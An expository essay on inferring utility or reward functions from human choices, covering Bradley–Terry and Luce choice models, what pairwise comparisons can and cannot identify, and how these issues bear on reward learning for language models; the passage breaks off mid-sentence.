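# Inferring reward or utility from human choices when preferences are comparative

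## Choices, preferences and reward functions

To infer utility from choices, an observer looks at which option a person took and which options they passed over, and tries to work out how much the person wanted each one. Economists do this with purchases, and psychologists with gambles and sweets. AI developers do it with people's judgements of machine outputs, because they want systems to pursue goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. In every case the data are choices among particular options, and the same choice usually fits several accounts of what the person values.

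*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) starts with an example in which Alice chooses one of three boxed lunches: an eggplant sandwich with a cookie, a turkey sandwich with a slice of cake, or a tuna sandwich with an apple. She takes the eggplant sandwich and cookie, and the problem is to infer how much she likes eggplant.

Suppose a woman chooses the only boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. She may like eggplant a great deal. Her box was also the only one with a cookie, so she may have accepted the sandwich to get the dessert. She may dislike turkey and tuna and have taken what remained. Or she may have had no preference and pointed at the nearest box. Her order slip would look the same in all four cases, so we can't tell from it how much she likes eggplant.

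### Utilities and choice models

A *preference* is a relation between options. Alice prefers one box to another if she would rather have it. Nobody observes a preference directly. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reserves "preference" for what is hidden and "choice" for observable behaviour. A *utility* is a number that the observer gives to an option, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. The *option set* is the set of alternatives the person chooses from, here the three boxes.

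Reward belongs to a different tradition, reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A *reward function* is a rule that scores states, actions or outputs, and developers train the system to score highly on it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with people's judgements, traces the term to experiments on animal conditioning. He also points out that it came with the assumption that the same state and action always earn the same score. But people's preferences change, sometimes while they are labelling a series of examples. *Reward learning* means estimating a reward function from human behaviour or judgements instead of writing it by hand. The estimate describes a person but is used as a training target for a machine, so errors in it can lead the machine to behave wrongly.

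To get from choices to utilities the observer needs a *choice model*, a formula that gives the probability of each choice from the utilities and the option set. It deals in probabilities because people are not perfectly consistent, and because things the observer cannot see (hurry, mood, what Alice had for breakfast) also affect what they pick. For two options the standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

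$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities of the two options. The probability depends only on the gap between them, and it is one half when they are equal. Suppose that the utility of a box is the sum of the utilities of its contents, as Jern and colleagues assume, and that Alice gives eggplant a utility of 2 and everything else 0. The gap between the eggplant box and the turkey box is then 2, so she chooses the eggplant box with probability 0.88.

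The extension to a larger option set $S$ bears the name of the psychologist Duncan Luce:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j}}$$

With all three boxes on offer, Alice takes the eggplant with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1 + 1) = 7.39/9.39$, or 0.79. Many researchers, including De Peuter and colleagues, call this version Bradley–Terry too, and multiply each utility by a constant $\beta$ that sets how closely choices follow utility. The person picks at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always takes the best option when $\beta$ is very large.

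Adding the tuna box lowered the probability of choosing the eggplant box from 0.88 to 0.79, but the odds between eggplant and turkey stayed at 7.39 to 1. This follows from an assumption built into Luce's formula, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Experiments can test whether people behave this way.

The observer now runs the model in reverse. Jern and colleagues do this with Bayes's rule:

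$$p(u \mid c, S) = \frac{p(c \mid u, S)\, p(u)}{p(c \mid S)}$$

The term $p(u)$ is what the observer believed about the utilities beforehand, $p(c \mid u, S)$ comes from the choice model, and the denominator is the probability of the choice averaged over every set of utilities the observer thinks possible. A choice that almost anyone would make, such as four sweets over one, has a high average probability and so carries little information. Take the four accounts of Alice's lunch, and suppose that the observer starts by giving each a 25% chance:

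| Account of Alice | Utilities (everything else 0) | Probability of her choice | Belief after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes eggplant | eggplant +2 | 0.79 | 29% |
| Likes cookies | cookie +2 | 0.79 | 29% |
| Dislikes turkey and tuna | turkey −2, tuna −2 | 0.79 | 29% |
| Has no preference | none | 0.33 | 12% |

Alice's choice therefore raises the probability that she likes eggplant only slightly, from 25% to 29%. If all three boxes had contained a cookie, it would have risen to 35%, since a taste for cookies would no longer explain her choice. But the probability that she dislikes turkey and tuna would also have been 35%. Both explanations imply the same differences in utility between the three sandwiches, so rearranging the desserts cannot distinguish them.

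### Three meanings of "comparative"

Researchers who call preferences comparative may be making any of three claims, each with different consequences for learning a reward function.

In the mildest sense, preferences are comparative because of how the data were collected. A researcher asked people which of two things they preferred, so each record is a comparison. We can't infer from this how people value things, because someone with a fixed utility for every lunch in the city would still produce comparisons if that was all anyone asked of her. Comparisons also don't show whether the chosen option was good. As Lambert notes, the answer a person chose from a language model is often merely better than the alternatives on the screen, and sometimes every answer is wrong.

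A stronger claim is that the value a person puts on an option depends on what they compare it with. *Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) reviews models in which people's satisfaction with a salary depends on its rank among other salaries, and others in which the utility of an outcome changes with the regret a person expects to feel about what they gave up. Utility can still be estimated in these models, but it is $u(x, S)$, which depends on the option set $S$ as well as the option $x$.

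The most radical claim is that people have no standing values underlying their comparisons. Vlaev and colleagues liken this view to a pan balance, which tips towards the heavier of two items without measuring the weight of either. Srivastava and Schrater (2012), in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, hold a view of this kind. In their model, a person learns which option was best in each set they have met, without storing a value for any single option. They think it likely that preferences "do not exist a priori and are induced via experience". They also prove that their model agrees with an ordinary utility ranking under three conditions: the person's preferences are the same in every context, they are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and the history of which options the person happened to see contains no useful information. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability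 and Incommensurability in Choice*, defend a related view, that people have no universal scale of value and can compare options only with respect to something narrower, such as a current goal.

On the other side, *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) shows that choices can look comparative even when the underlying utilities are fixed. The paper addresses the *context effect*, a change in the odds of choosing one option over another when a third is added, which many psychologists had taken as proof that people have no stable preferences. Howes and colleagues assume a person who can only roughly estimate each option's worth. Such a person does better, on average, by also comparing the options on each feature. Adding an option adds comparisons, which shift the estimates and can change the choice even though the utilities stay the same.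 De Peuter and colleagues build their learning method on this account.

I would be a mistake, then, to read context effects as a refutation of stable utilities.

Steady choices do not refute the radical view either, because, as Vlaev and colleagues observe, someone who only ever compares options will appear to have stable values if they keep meeting the same alternatives. Fifteen years after that review, Chater still called the question "very fundamental" when Singh put it to him in *Nicholas Chater On Behavioral Economics* (2026).

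These views have different implications for reward learning when a system encounters new options. If people have stable utilities, a model that corrects for context can use choices from one set of options to predict choices from another. If an option's value depends on the set it appears in, someone has to decide which set the system should assume. If people only compare options and have no underlying utilities, an inferred utility is a summary of past choices and is reliable only in situations similar to the ones where those choices were made.

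Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more modest doubt about AI training in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They accept that annotators, the people who judge outputs for developers, often have real preferences, especially where one answer is clearly better. But on contested questions, they argue, some annotators have no opinion and answer because the task requires it, while others form a preference on the spot. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

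### Why reward learning relies on comparisons

A developer could ask annotators to write good answers, to score answers, or to say which of two answers is better. Lambert gives the usual argument against relying on written answers, which is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Developers commonly ask annotators to compare answers rather than score them. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training.

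Scores are hard to calibrate because one person may give a 7 to something another would give a 5, and the same person may score more harshly at some times than at others. Comparisons avoid this, since only the order matters. They also seem to be easier to make. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 people in each. Some people estimated numbers (such as the age of a person in a photograph or the distance between two cities), and others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could compare the two groups, so someone who guessed 40 for one face and 35 for the next was counted as judging the first person older.

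People who compared items directly made fewer errors. They got 17% of the city distances wrong, against 46% for people who gave numbers, and 6% of the circle sizes, against 18%. They were also faster in all seven tasks; the median time for counting spelling mistakes was 144 seconds instead of 525. This is a little surprising, because anyone who can score two items can also rank them. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare items by first scoring each one in their heads.

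The evidence is thinner for preferences, where there is no correct answer. Only two of the tasks were of this kind, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, and for these the researchers could measure only how often people disagreed with one another. Disagreement fell from 31% to 29% for taglines and from 27% to 22% for search results when people compared items instead of scoring them. A single comparison also carries less information, one bit, while a score might take any of a hundred values. In Shah and colleagues' analysis, with $n$ judgements spread over $d$ items, the squared error per item grows in proportion to $d\sigma^2/n$ for both methods, where $\sigma$ is the noise in a single judgement, but the constants differ. Comparing is therefore more accurate only if its noise is low enough, which they suggest checking with a small pilot on items with known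 answers.

Comparisons and ratings do not always measure the same thing. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, found a rank correlation of only about 0.45 between the two sets of results. It also found that people finished each page about six seconds faster when they compared than when they rated.

Comparisons are least reliable when the options are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again three days later and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the pattern fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which a small gap in utility gives a choice probability near one half. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on judging generated video, also describes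 near-ties as a problem for comparisons and cites an earlier system whose annotators reached about 89% agreement by answering yes-or-no questions instead.

### From choices to a reward function

Anyone who wants to turn choices like Alice's into a reward function has seven jobs to do, roughly in this order.

1. Work out what the choices could determine even in unlimited supply. Three of the four accounts of Alice's lunch predict her order equally well.
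2. Collect choices that can expose a dislike, for instance by letting her walk away without a lunch.
3. Test whether her choice between two boxes changes when a third appears.
4. Fit a choice model that allows for whatever the test found, so that an effect of the menu does not end up in the utility of eggplant.
5. Extend the method to sequences of actions, where nobody hands Alice a menu and the observer has to assume what else she could have done.
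6. Decide which comparative effects belong to her values. If she enjoys her lunch more because a colleague's is worse, a system that orders for her could treat that as something to promote or as something to leave out.
7. Train the system on the result, knowing that it will choose among lunches that Alice has never seen.

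## What comparisons can determine about utility

Rearranging the desserts could not distinguish between two accounts of Alice's lunch, which give the eggplant, turkey and tuna sandwiches utilities of either 2, 0 and 0 or 0, −2 and −2. Subtracting 2 from every utility in the first account gives the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, subtracting the same number from every utility doesn't change the probability of any choice, so an observer can't distinguish between the accounts however many choices they collect.

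### Adding a constant to every utility

The proof takes one line. Add the same constant $c$ to the utility of every option, and the gap between any two options stays where it was:

$$(u_A + c) - (u_B + c) = u_A - u_B$$

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on this gap, so it stays the same too. A bigger menu doesn't help. In Luce's formula the constant multiplies the top and the bottom by $e^c$, which cancels:

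$$\frac{e^{u_i + c}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{u_i}}{e^c \sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j}} = P(i \mid S)$$

Suppose that Alice gives three lunches utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and that her colleague Ben gives the same lunches −1, −2 and −3. Lunches next to each other in the ranking are one unit apart for both people, so each person chooses the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. The best and worst lunches are two units apart, so each person chooses the best over the worst 88% of the time. Now let zero be the utility of having no lunch. This *zero point* separates what a person would rather have from what they would rather do without. Alice would be glad to have either of the first two lunches and doesn't mind the third, while Ben would rather go hungry than eat any of them. A caterer could not tell which person was which from records of their choices between pairs of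 lunches, even after a year of daily choices.

The gaps are *identifiable*, meaning that an observer could recover them from unlimited data if the choice model is correct. Solving the formula for the gap gives $u_A - u_B = \ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$, so a probability of 73% corresponds to a gap of about 1.

Anyone who wants numerical utilities has to choose the constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero, a common choice. Alice and Ben then both get utilities of 1, 0 and −1 for the three lunches. The minus sign on the last lunch isn't evidence of dislike, since Alice doesn't mind that lunch and Ben dislikes all three. A Bayesian observer who starts out believing that utilities near zero are most likely will also settle on numbers close to 1, 0 and −1 for both people, and further comparisons won't correct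 the mistake.

### One unknown constant for every prompt

Annotators usually compare two answers to the same *prompt*, the request that a user types. If the scores $r(x, y)$ fit the comparisons between answers $y$ to each prompt $x$, then so do the scores $r(x, y) + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is any constant for that prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". Suppose a reward model gives two answers about tax 5 and 4, and two answers about cake 1 and 0. Scores of 0 and −1 for tax and 7 and 6 for cake would fit the same comparisons, even though they put the cake answers above the tax answers.

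Comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave a reward model's scores free to shift by a constant. This causes trouble when developers combine several models to guard against the errors of any one. As *Helping or Herding?* (2023) explains, the models' scores may be shifted by different constants for the same prompt, so their minimum or median is meaningless. The paper adds a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar one. Both penalties make scores comparable across models, but they pull the scores of two terrible answers towards the same average as those of two excellent ones.

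The constants also matter when developers pool answers to many prompts and keep the best. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts with four answers each, which annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. When they kept the 30% of answers with the highest reward-model scores, mean helpfulness was 3.20 to 3.33 across the six main reward models, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from a separate set of answers, and selected again. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged but lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

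Removing the constants did harm, so they were evidently not arbitrary, and the raw scores held some information about which prompts had good answers. The largest loss was in a model that its developers had trained on comparisons, even though comparisons don't determine this information. It probably arises because one network scores every prompt, so a fault that lowers an answer's score on one prompt lowers scores on others too.

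Ratings of single answers give more direct information than comparisons about the average utility of a prompt's answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. In the larger size, adding this target raised the helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.12 points. The model without it ranked answers within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%), so choosing a model by within-prompt ranking alone would have favored the one that selected less helpful answers.

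### Weak preferences and noisy choosers

The constant $\beta$, which sets how closely choices follow utility, creates a separate ambiguity. With it, the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_A - u_B)}}$$

and only the product of $\beta$ and the gap affects the choice. A gap of 1 with $\beta = 1$ gives 73%, and so does a gap of 2 with $\beta = 0.5$. Someone with a mild preference who orders carefully looks just like someone with a strong preference who orders in a hurry. (If $\beta$ could be negative, the same choices would even fit a person who wants the opposite of everything she picks.)

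Asking an annotator to compare the same two answers again does not reveal whether the answers were close or the annotator was careless. In either case, an annotator who picks one answer 73% of the time would repeat their earlier choice $0.73^2 + 0.27^2$, or 61%, of the time. So when an annotator reverses a verdict three days later, either explanation could be correct.

The usual way to set the scale of utility is to measure it in units of the noise in people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model follows if a person's liking for an option at any moment is its utility plus a random error from a particular fixed distribution. Setting $\beta = 1$ fixes the spread of that error, so utility differences are measured relative to that spread.

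The unknown scale of utility is harmless for one person. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares it to stating rewards in dollars or cents. The scale matters when an observer adds up utilities from different people. Suppose Alice and Ben must share a lunch. She chooses eggplant over turkey 73% of the time, and he chooses turkey over eggplant 88% of the time. Under a logistic choice model with equal noise, the utility gap between the two lunches is 1 for Alice and 2 for Ben, so turkey has the higher total utility. But if Alice's choices are three times as noisy as Ben's, her gap is 3 in his units, and eggplant has the higher total. We can't tell from their choices which assumption about noise is right.

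The ambiguity grows if the noise can differ between options. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that allows this, because annotators agree about some answers and split over others. Bradley–Terry can represent a split vote only as a smaller gap. In the Gaussian model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each option has an average utility $r$ and a noise level $s$:

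$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that the probabilities all stay the same if we add a constant to every average, or multiply every average and every noise level by the same positive number.

With only a few options, even more combinations of averages and noise levels fit the same choice probabilities. Three lunches with averages of 2, 1 and 0, each with a noise level of 0.71, give choice probabilities of 84% for each neighbouring pair and 98% for the outer pair. Averages of 2.5, 1.5 and 0 with noise levels of 0.40, 0.92 and 1.19 give the same three probabilities, but the lunches are no longer evenly spaced: the lower gap is 1.5 times the upper one. Comparisons with more lunches would rule out some of these alternatives, since the number of pairs grows faster than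 the number of unknowns. The constant and the common multiplier would still be undetermined, though Fang and colleagues prove that judging single answers against two fixed standards would determine both.

### Order, size and zero point

An observer may want to know the order of a person's preferences, the size of the differences between them, or where the zero point lies.

Perfectly consistent choices reveal only how a person ranks the options. If Alice always takes eggplant over turkey and turkey over tuna, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit her choices, and so do 100, 1 and 0. Noisy choices can also reveal the size of a difference in utility, because people err more often when options are close. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, but warn that the inference depends heavily on the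 exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

Choices between gambles can reveal the relative sizes of differences in utility without any assumption about noise. Suppose Alice maximises expected utility and can choose between a turkey sandwich for certain and a gamble that gives eggplant with probability $p$ and tuna otherwise. If her utilities for eggplant, turkey and tuna are 2, 1 and 0, she will be indifferent when $p$ is 50%. If they are 100, 1 and 0, she will be indifferent at 1%. Skalse and colleagues draw on von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that such choices determine utility up to an added constant and a positive multiplier. The choices therefore don't determine the zero point. Ben, whose utilities for the same sandwiches are −1, −2 and −3, is also indifferent at 50%.

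Annotators' grades, such as "slightly better", also give a rough idea of how strongly they prefer one option to another. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, object that developers lose these finer grades, as well as ties, when they keep only wins and losses. But a grade of this kind is still a comparison, so it can't be used to find the zero point of utility. For that, the observer has to let people take nothing or ask them to judge an option on its own.

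Most of these results assume unlimited data. Decision theorists often argue that if a person's complete preferences fit only one utility function, apart from the constant and multiplier, then enough choices will reveal it. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that this does not follow. (This Lambert is an economist, not the author of the textbook on human feedback.)

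Their counterexample applies to a choice among three lunches. Suppose Alice's choices between gambles over the lunches fit utilities of 2, 1 and 0. An analyst divides these numbers by 10 and adds a constant so that their squares sum to 1, which gives about 0.67, 0.57 and 0.47. Dividing by 100 instead gives about 0.587, 0.577 and 0.567. Both sets fit all her choices exactly. But if the analyst uses a larger divisor each time more data arrive, the utilities of all three lunches approach 0.577, which would mean that Alice has no preference among them.

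The problem disappears in a setting with more structure. Chambers and colleagues use gambles over money, where the analyst already knows that more money is better, and set the utility of the smallest sum at 0 and the largest at 1. For most standard theories of choice under uncertainty, utilities that fit a growing set of well-chosen comparisons then converge on the true ones. The paper also covers people who make mistakes. It does not require Bradley–Terry noise, only that people choose the better option more than half the time, by some fixed margin.

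When choices are noisy, however, the bound on the error shrinks slowly. In one setting the paper covers, where five quantities describe each option, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many choices. The results also do not carry over directly to lunches or chatbot answers, which involve nothing like money that everyone is known to want more of.

### Measuring strength of preference with money

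Developers rarely ask people to compare complete models. They ask people to compare answers to one prompt at a time, and hope that the combined judgments identify the preferred model. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison between answers can always find the model the developer prefers.

The proof needs two models and two prompts. Model A is better on a medical question, and model B is better on a question about style. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and prefers model A overall, while the other cares more about style and prefers model B. Because their comparisons are identical, the algorithm gives them both the same model, which is the wrong choice for one of them. In the paper's illustration, model B wins on two of three prompts with small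 improvements worth 0.2 each, while model A wins on the third by correcting a medical error, an improvement worth 100.

The unknown constants don't affect the comparison between the two models. Both models answer every prompt, so a constant for the medical question adds the same amount to both totals. However, the algorithm lacks the size of a gap on one prompt relative to a gap on another.

If Bradley–Terry holds, choice frequencies could in principle show how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum doubt this. They compare two improvements to an answer, avoiding an obvious spelling mistake and avoiding dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the model would treat the improvements as equally important. Bradley–Terry measures gaps in units of noise, so a gap reflects how reliably people notice that one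 answer is better, which can differ greatly from how much they care. Large gaps are also very hard to measure. An annotator picks the worse answer about once in 1,100 comparisons when the gap is 7 and about once in 1.2 million when it is 14, but real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. One annotator would pay 6.34 to replace a spreadsheet error message with a proper explanation of data structures. A more formal definition of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13. Annotators reported that naming a sum made each judgement take only 6–10% longer.

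The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred overall. It compared direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on wins and losses without a separate reward model, with a version that used the sums of money. The version using the sums favoured the model annotators preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for standard DPO. Using the sums to train a full language model raised its win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 3.8% to 5.9%. The model did worse where the preferred answer was better only in style, producing that answer 55.6% of the time instead of 66.7%.

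These gains are less certain than the theorem. The researchers tried several designs for the three-prompt test in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the result. The study had only five annotators, who did not actually pay any money, and they agreed with one another on about 67% of a small set of shared examples. The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a given person. Because annotators use money differently, the researchers divided each person's dollar amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

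Even a perfect record of what Ben would pay to swap one option for another would not determine the zero point of his utility scale. He might pay three dollars to swap tuna for turkey and still prefer to have neither.

### The case for using only the order

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that if we can access rewards only through pairwise comparisons, it is unclear that any meaningful numerical reward exists beyond the order these comparisons give. They call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct".

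In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, so the choice depends only on the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block propose judging such methods by *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the chosen answer to a reference answer. They prove that best-of-N achieves the highest possible win rate if N is suitable and the reward model orders typical pairs of answers nearly correctly.

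This is persuasive for one prompt at a time, which is the case they analyse. But a developer who averages win rates over many prompts counts a corrected spelling mistake and a corrected medical error as one win each, which by default treats the two preferences as equally strong. Anyone who has to weigh improvements on one prompt against improvements on another needs some measure of relative strength, even if people had no such numbers in mind before being asked.

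How much the missing information matters depends on the use. Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, an ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result. This is true when picking the best answer to a prompt, but not when blocking answers as unsafe if they score below a fixed threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step for thresholds like this, because a single Bradley–Terry score can't be interpreted as a probability.

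| Use | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several answers to one prompt | Order | A constant moves every score together |
| Predict a choice between two options | Differences, in units of noise | The Bradley–Terry formula uses nothing else |
| Choose between two models that answer the same prompts | Differences on one scale for all prompts | Each prompt's constant adds equally to both totals |
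| Keep the best answers from many prompts | Differences and a common level for all prompts | A prompt's constant can move all its answers in or out |
| Withhold an answer when all are bad | Zero point | The best of a bad set still comes first |
| Decide whether to order Ben any lunch | Zero point | His choices between lunches match Alice's |
| Decide whether to end a task early | Zero point | A constant added at every step changes the value of continuing |

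## Collecting choices that show dislikes as well as likes

Choices between lunches can't show the caterer that Ben dislikes all three and Alice dislikes none. She has to ask something else, such as whether they want one more item in the box, which box they would turn down, whether they would rather have nothing, or what they think of a single lunch.

### Adding one item

Suppose Alice can have a cookie, or the same cookie with a turkey sandwich. Call the cookie $A$ and the sandwich $X$. If utilities add up, and leaving an item out counts as zero, the cookie cancels:

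$$P(\{A,X\} \text{ over } \{A\}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A+u_X-u_A)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u_X}}$$

The probability now depends only on the utility of the sandwich. If Alice takes the box with the sandwich half the time, she doesn't care whether she gets it. If she takes it 27% of the time, $u_X = \ln(0.27/0.73)$, or about −1. She then has an *aversion* to turkey, meaning its utility is below the zero point, not just lower than that of something she likes more.

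This question can separate two explanations of Alice's original order that her choices among the three boxes could not. If she likes eggplant and is indifferent to turkey, she should accept the sandwich half the time. If she dislikes turkey, with a utility of −2, she should accept it 12% of the time. An observer who thinks the two explanations equally likely should assign a 64% probability to the dislike after one refusal, and 94% after five refusals in a row.

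The sign of the utility is more reliable than its size, which is still in units of noise, but establishing even the sign takes a fair number of choices. If Alice accepts the sandwich in 27 of 100 choices, the 95% interval for its utility runs from about −1.4 to −0.6. If she accepts it in 3 of 11, nearly the same share, the interval runs from −2.3 to 0.3, which includes zero. People seem to understand that repetition matters. In one of the experiments by Jern and colleagues, 30 people judged that someone who made the same choice several times had a stronger preference than someone who made it once.

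Leaving an item out counts as zero only if Alice has to eat whatever she takes. If she can leave the turkey uneaten, the box with turkey is almost as good to her as the box without it, and she may choose it half the time even though she hates turkey. The caterer would conclude that she was indifferent to turkey.

The utility of a combination also isn't always the sum of the utilities of its parts. Jern and colleagues give the example of ice cream and tomatoes, which taste worse together than apart, and of a Blu-ray disc, which is worth little without a player. The question measures $u(A,X) - u(A)$, the value of $X$ to someone who already has $A$. Alice might refuse turkey with a cookie but welcome it with a bowl of soup, so the caterer should repeat the question, pairing turkey with different foods. Alice may also refuse for reasons other than taste, such as calories or not wanting to waste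 food.

Finally, the answer doesn't show whether a person wants lunch at all. Ben may like having a cookie added to his lunch and still wish he had neither.

### What observers infer from candies and electric shocks

Jern and colleagues studied how well people infer preferences from others' choices when the items are bad instead of good. They gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices. In each choice, a person had taken an option that included an item called X. For 43 students the items were candies, and they ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a preference for X. The other 42 read that the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a tolerance for X. In 2011, Jern, Lucas and Kemp had proposed a task for studying such inferences in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*,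 because existing data were too coarse to test models of them thoroughly.

Their model infers utilities from a card the same way it would from Alice's lunch order. It starts by assigning each candy a utility of about 4 and each shock about −4, both with a standard deviation of 2. After inferring the utilities from each card, it ranks the cards by the expected utility of X. The researchers did not fit the model to the students' answers, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for candies and 0.90 for shocks.

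A few of the cards show where likes and dislikes part ways. A rank near 47 means strong evidence in favour of X:

| The person took | Average rank, candies | Average rank, shocks | Model's utility for X, candies | Model's utility for X, shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone, over a set of four others | 44.4 | 23.5 | 5.73 | −4.00 |
| X and three others, over a single item | 12.6 | 28.5 | 4.00 | −2.27 |
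| X and one other, over a single item | 17.9 | 30.2 | 4.12 | −2.84 |
| X alone, over four others offered singly | 42.3 | 43.1 | 5.16 | −2.84 |

Someone who gives up four candies to get candy X must want X badly, but anyone would take one shock instead of four. The model's estimate of X therefore changes a great deal when the items are candies and not at all when they are shocks. Taking four shocks that include X instead of one other shock is much more surprising, and it raises the model's estimate of X more than any other choice. The students placed this choice only in the middle of their rankings, and disagreed about it more than about any other card. They were most impressed by someone who took X over four other single shocks, though this shows only that X was probably the least bad of the five.

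Much of the disagreement seems to come from two readings of "tolerance". Ten students ranked the cards almost exactly by the expected utility of X, that is, by how bearable the shock seemed. Another 13 ranked them by the probability that X was the least bad shock. Six more fitted neither rule well, and the remaining ten were too varied to group. With candies, 32 of the 41 students in the analysis fell into a single group. So when every option is bad, observers disagree about whether a choice is evidence about the chosen option itself or only about how it compares with the rest.

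The researchers told the students whether the items were good or bad, which a reward learner usually isn't told. The model had the same help, since its prior gives a candy only about a 2% chance of being disliked. Without that help, the most persuasive candy card becomes ambiguous. A woman who gives X a utility of 6 and the other four candies 1 each will take X over the set of four 88% of the time. She will take X just as often if she gives it a utility of 0, gives three of the others 1 each, and dislikes the fourth, liquorice, with a utility of −5.

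Jern and colleagues left out the choice that would settle this, between $\{A,X\}$ and $\{A\}$. They reasoned that when all the items are desirable, the larger set is obviously better, so the choice reveals nothing about X. That is sensible for their purposes, but when the observer doesn't know whether X is desirable, this is one of the most useful choices to collect. The people on the cards were also hypothetical, so the experiment tests how observers reason and can't show whether they would be right about a real person.

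### Choosing, rejecting and naming the worst

Asking people which option they would reject might also reveal their dislikes. When there are two options, rejecting one means keeping the other. So if people use the same utilities, with the same amount of noise, when choosing and when rejecting, the share who choose an option and the share who reject it should add up to 100%.

*Choosing versus Rejecting* (Shafir, 1993) reported that people's choices and rejections can imply different preferences. In one custody dispute, participants compared a parent who was average in every respect with one who had marked strengths and weaknesses, such as a very close relationship with the child and a lot of travel for work. When asked who should get custody, 64% chose the second parent. When asked who should be denied it, 55% named that same parent. The two figures total 119%, whereas consistent preferences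 would give 100%. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the choices put the second parent's utility 0.58 above the average parent's, while the rejections put it 0.20 below. Shafir explained this by saying that people look for strengths when they choose and weaknesses when they reject, and the second parent had more of both.

Shafir's finding, which would let a reward learner give dislikes more weight by asking people to reject options, has not held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the custody problem with about 7,900 people, and the two shares added up to about 93%, a small effect in the opposite direction. *Accentuation and Compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reran all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two gave results like his, two gave the opposite, and four showed no effect.

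Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for another account, in which people respond more strongly to the difference between two options when they choose than when they reject. A choice model would represent this as a larger $\beta$ for choosing, with the same utilities for both tasks. Anyone who pools the two kinds of answer should therefore estimate a separate $\beta$ for each, and shouldn't expect people's rejections to reveal dislikes that their choices would not.

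In a *best–worst* question, people name both the best and the worst option in a set. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since with four options the two answers settle five of the six pairs. The usual formula for the worst answer is Luce's formula with the sign of every utility reversed:

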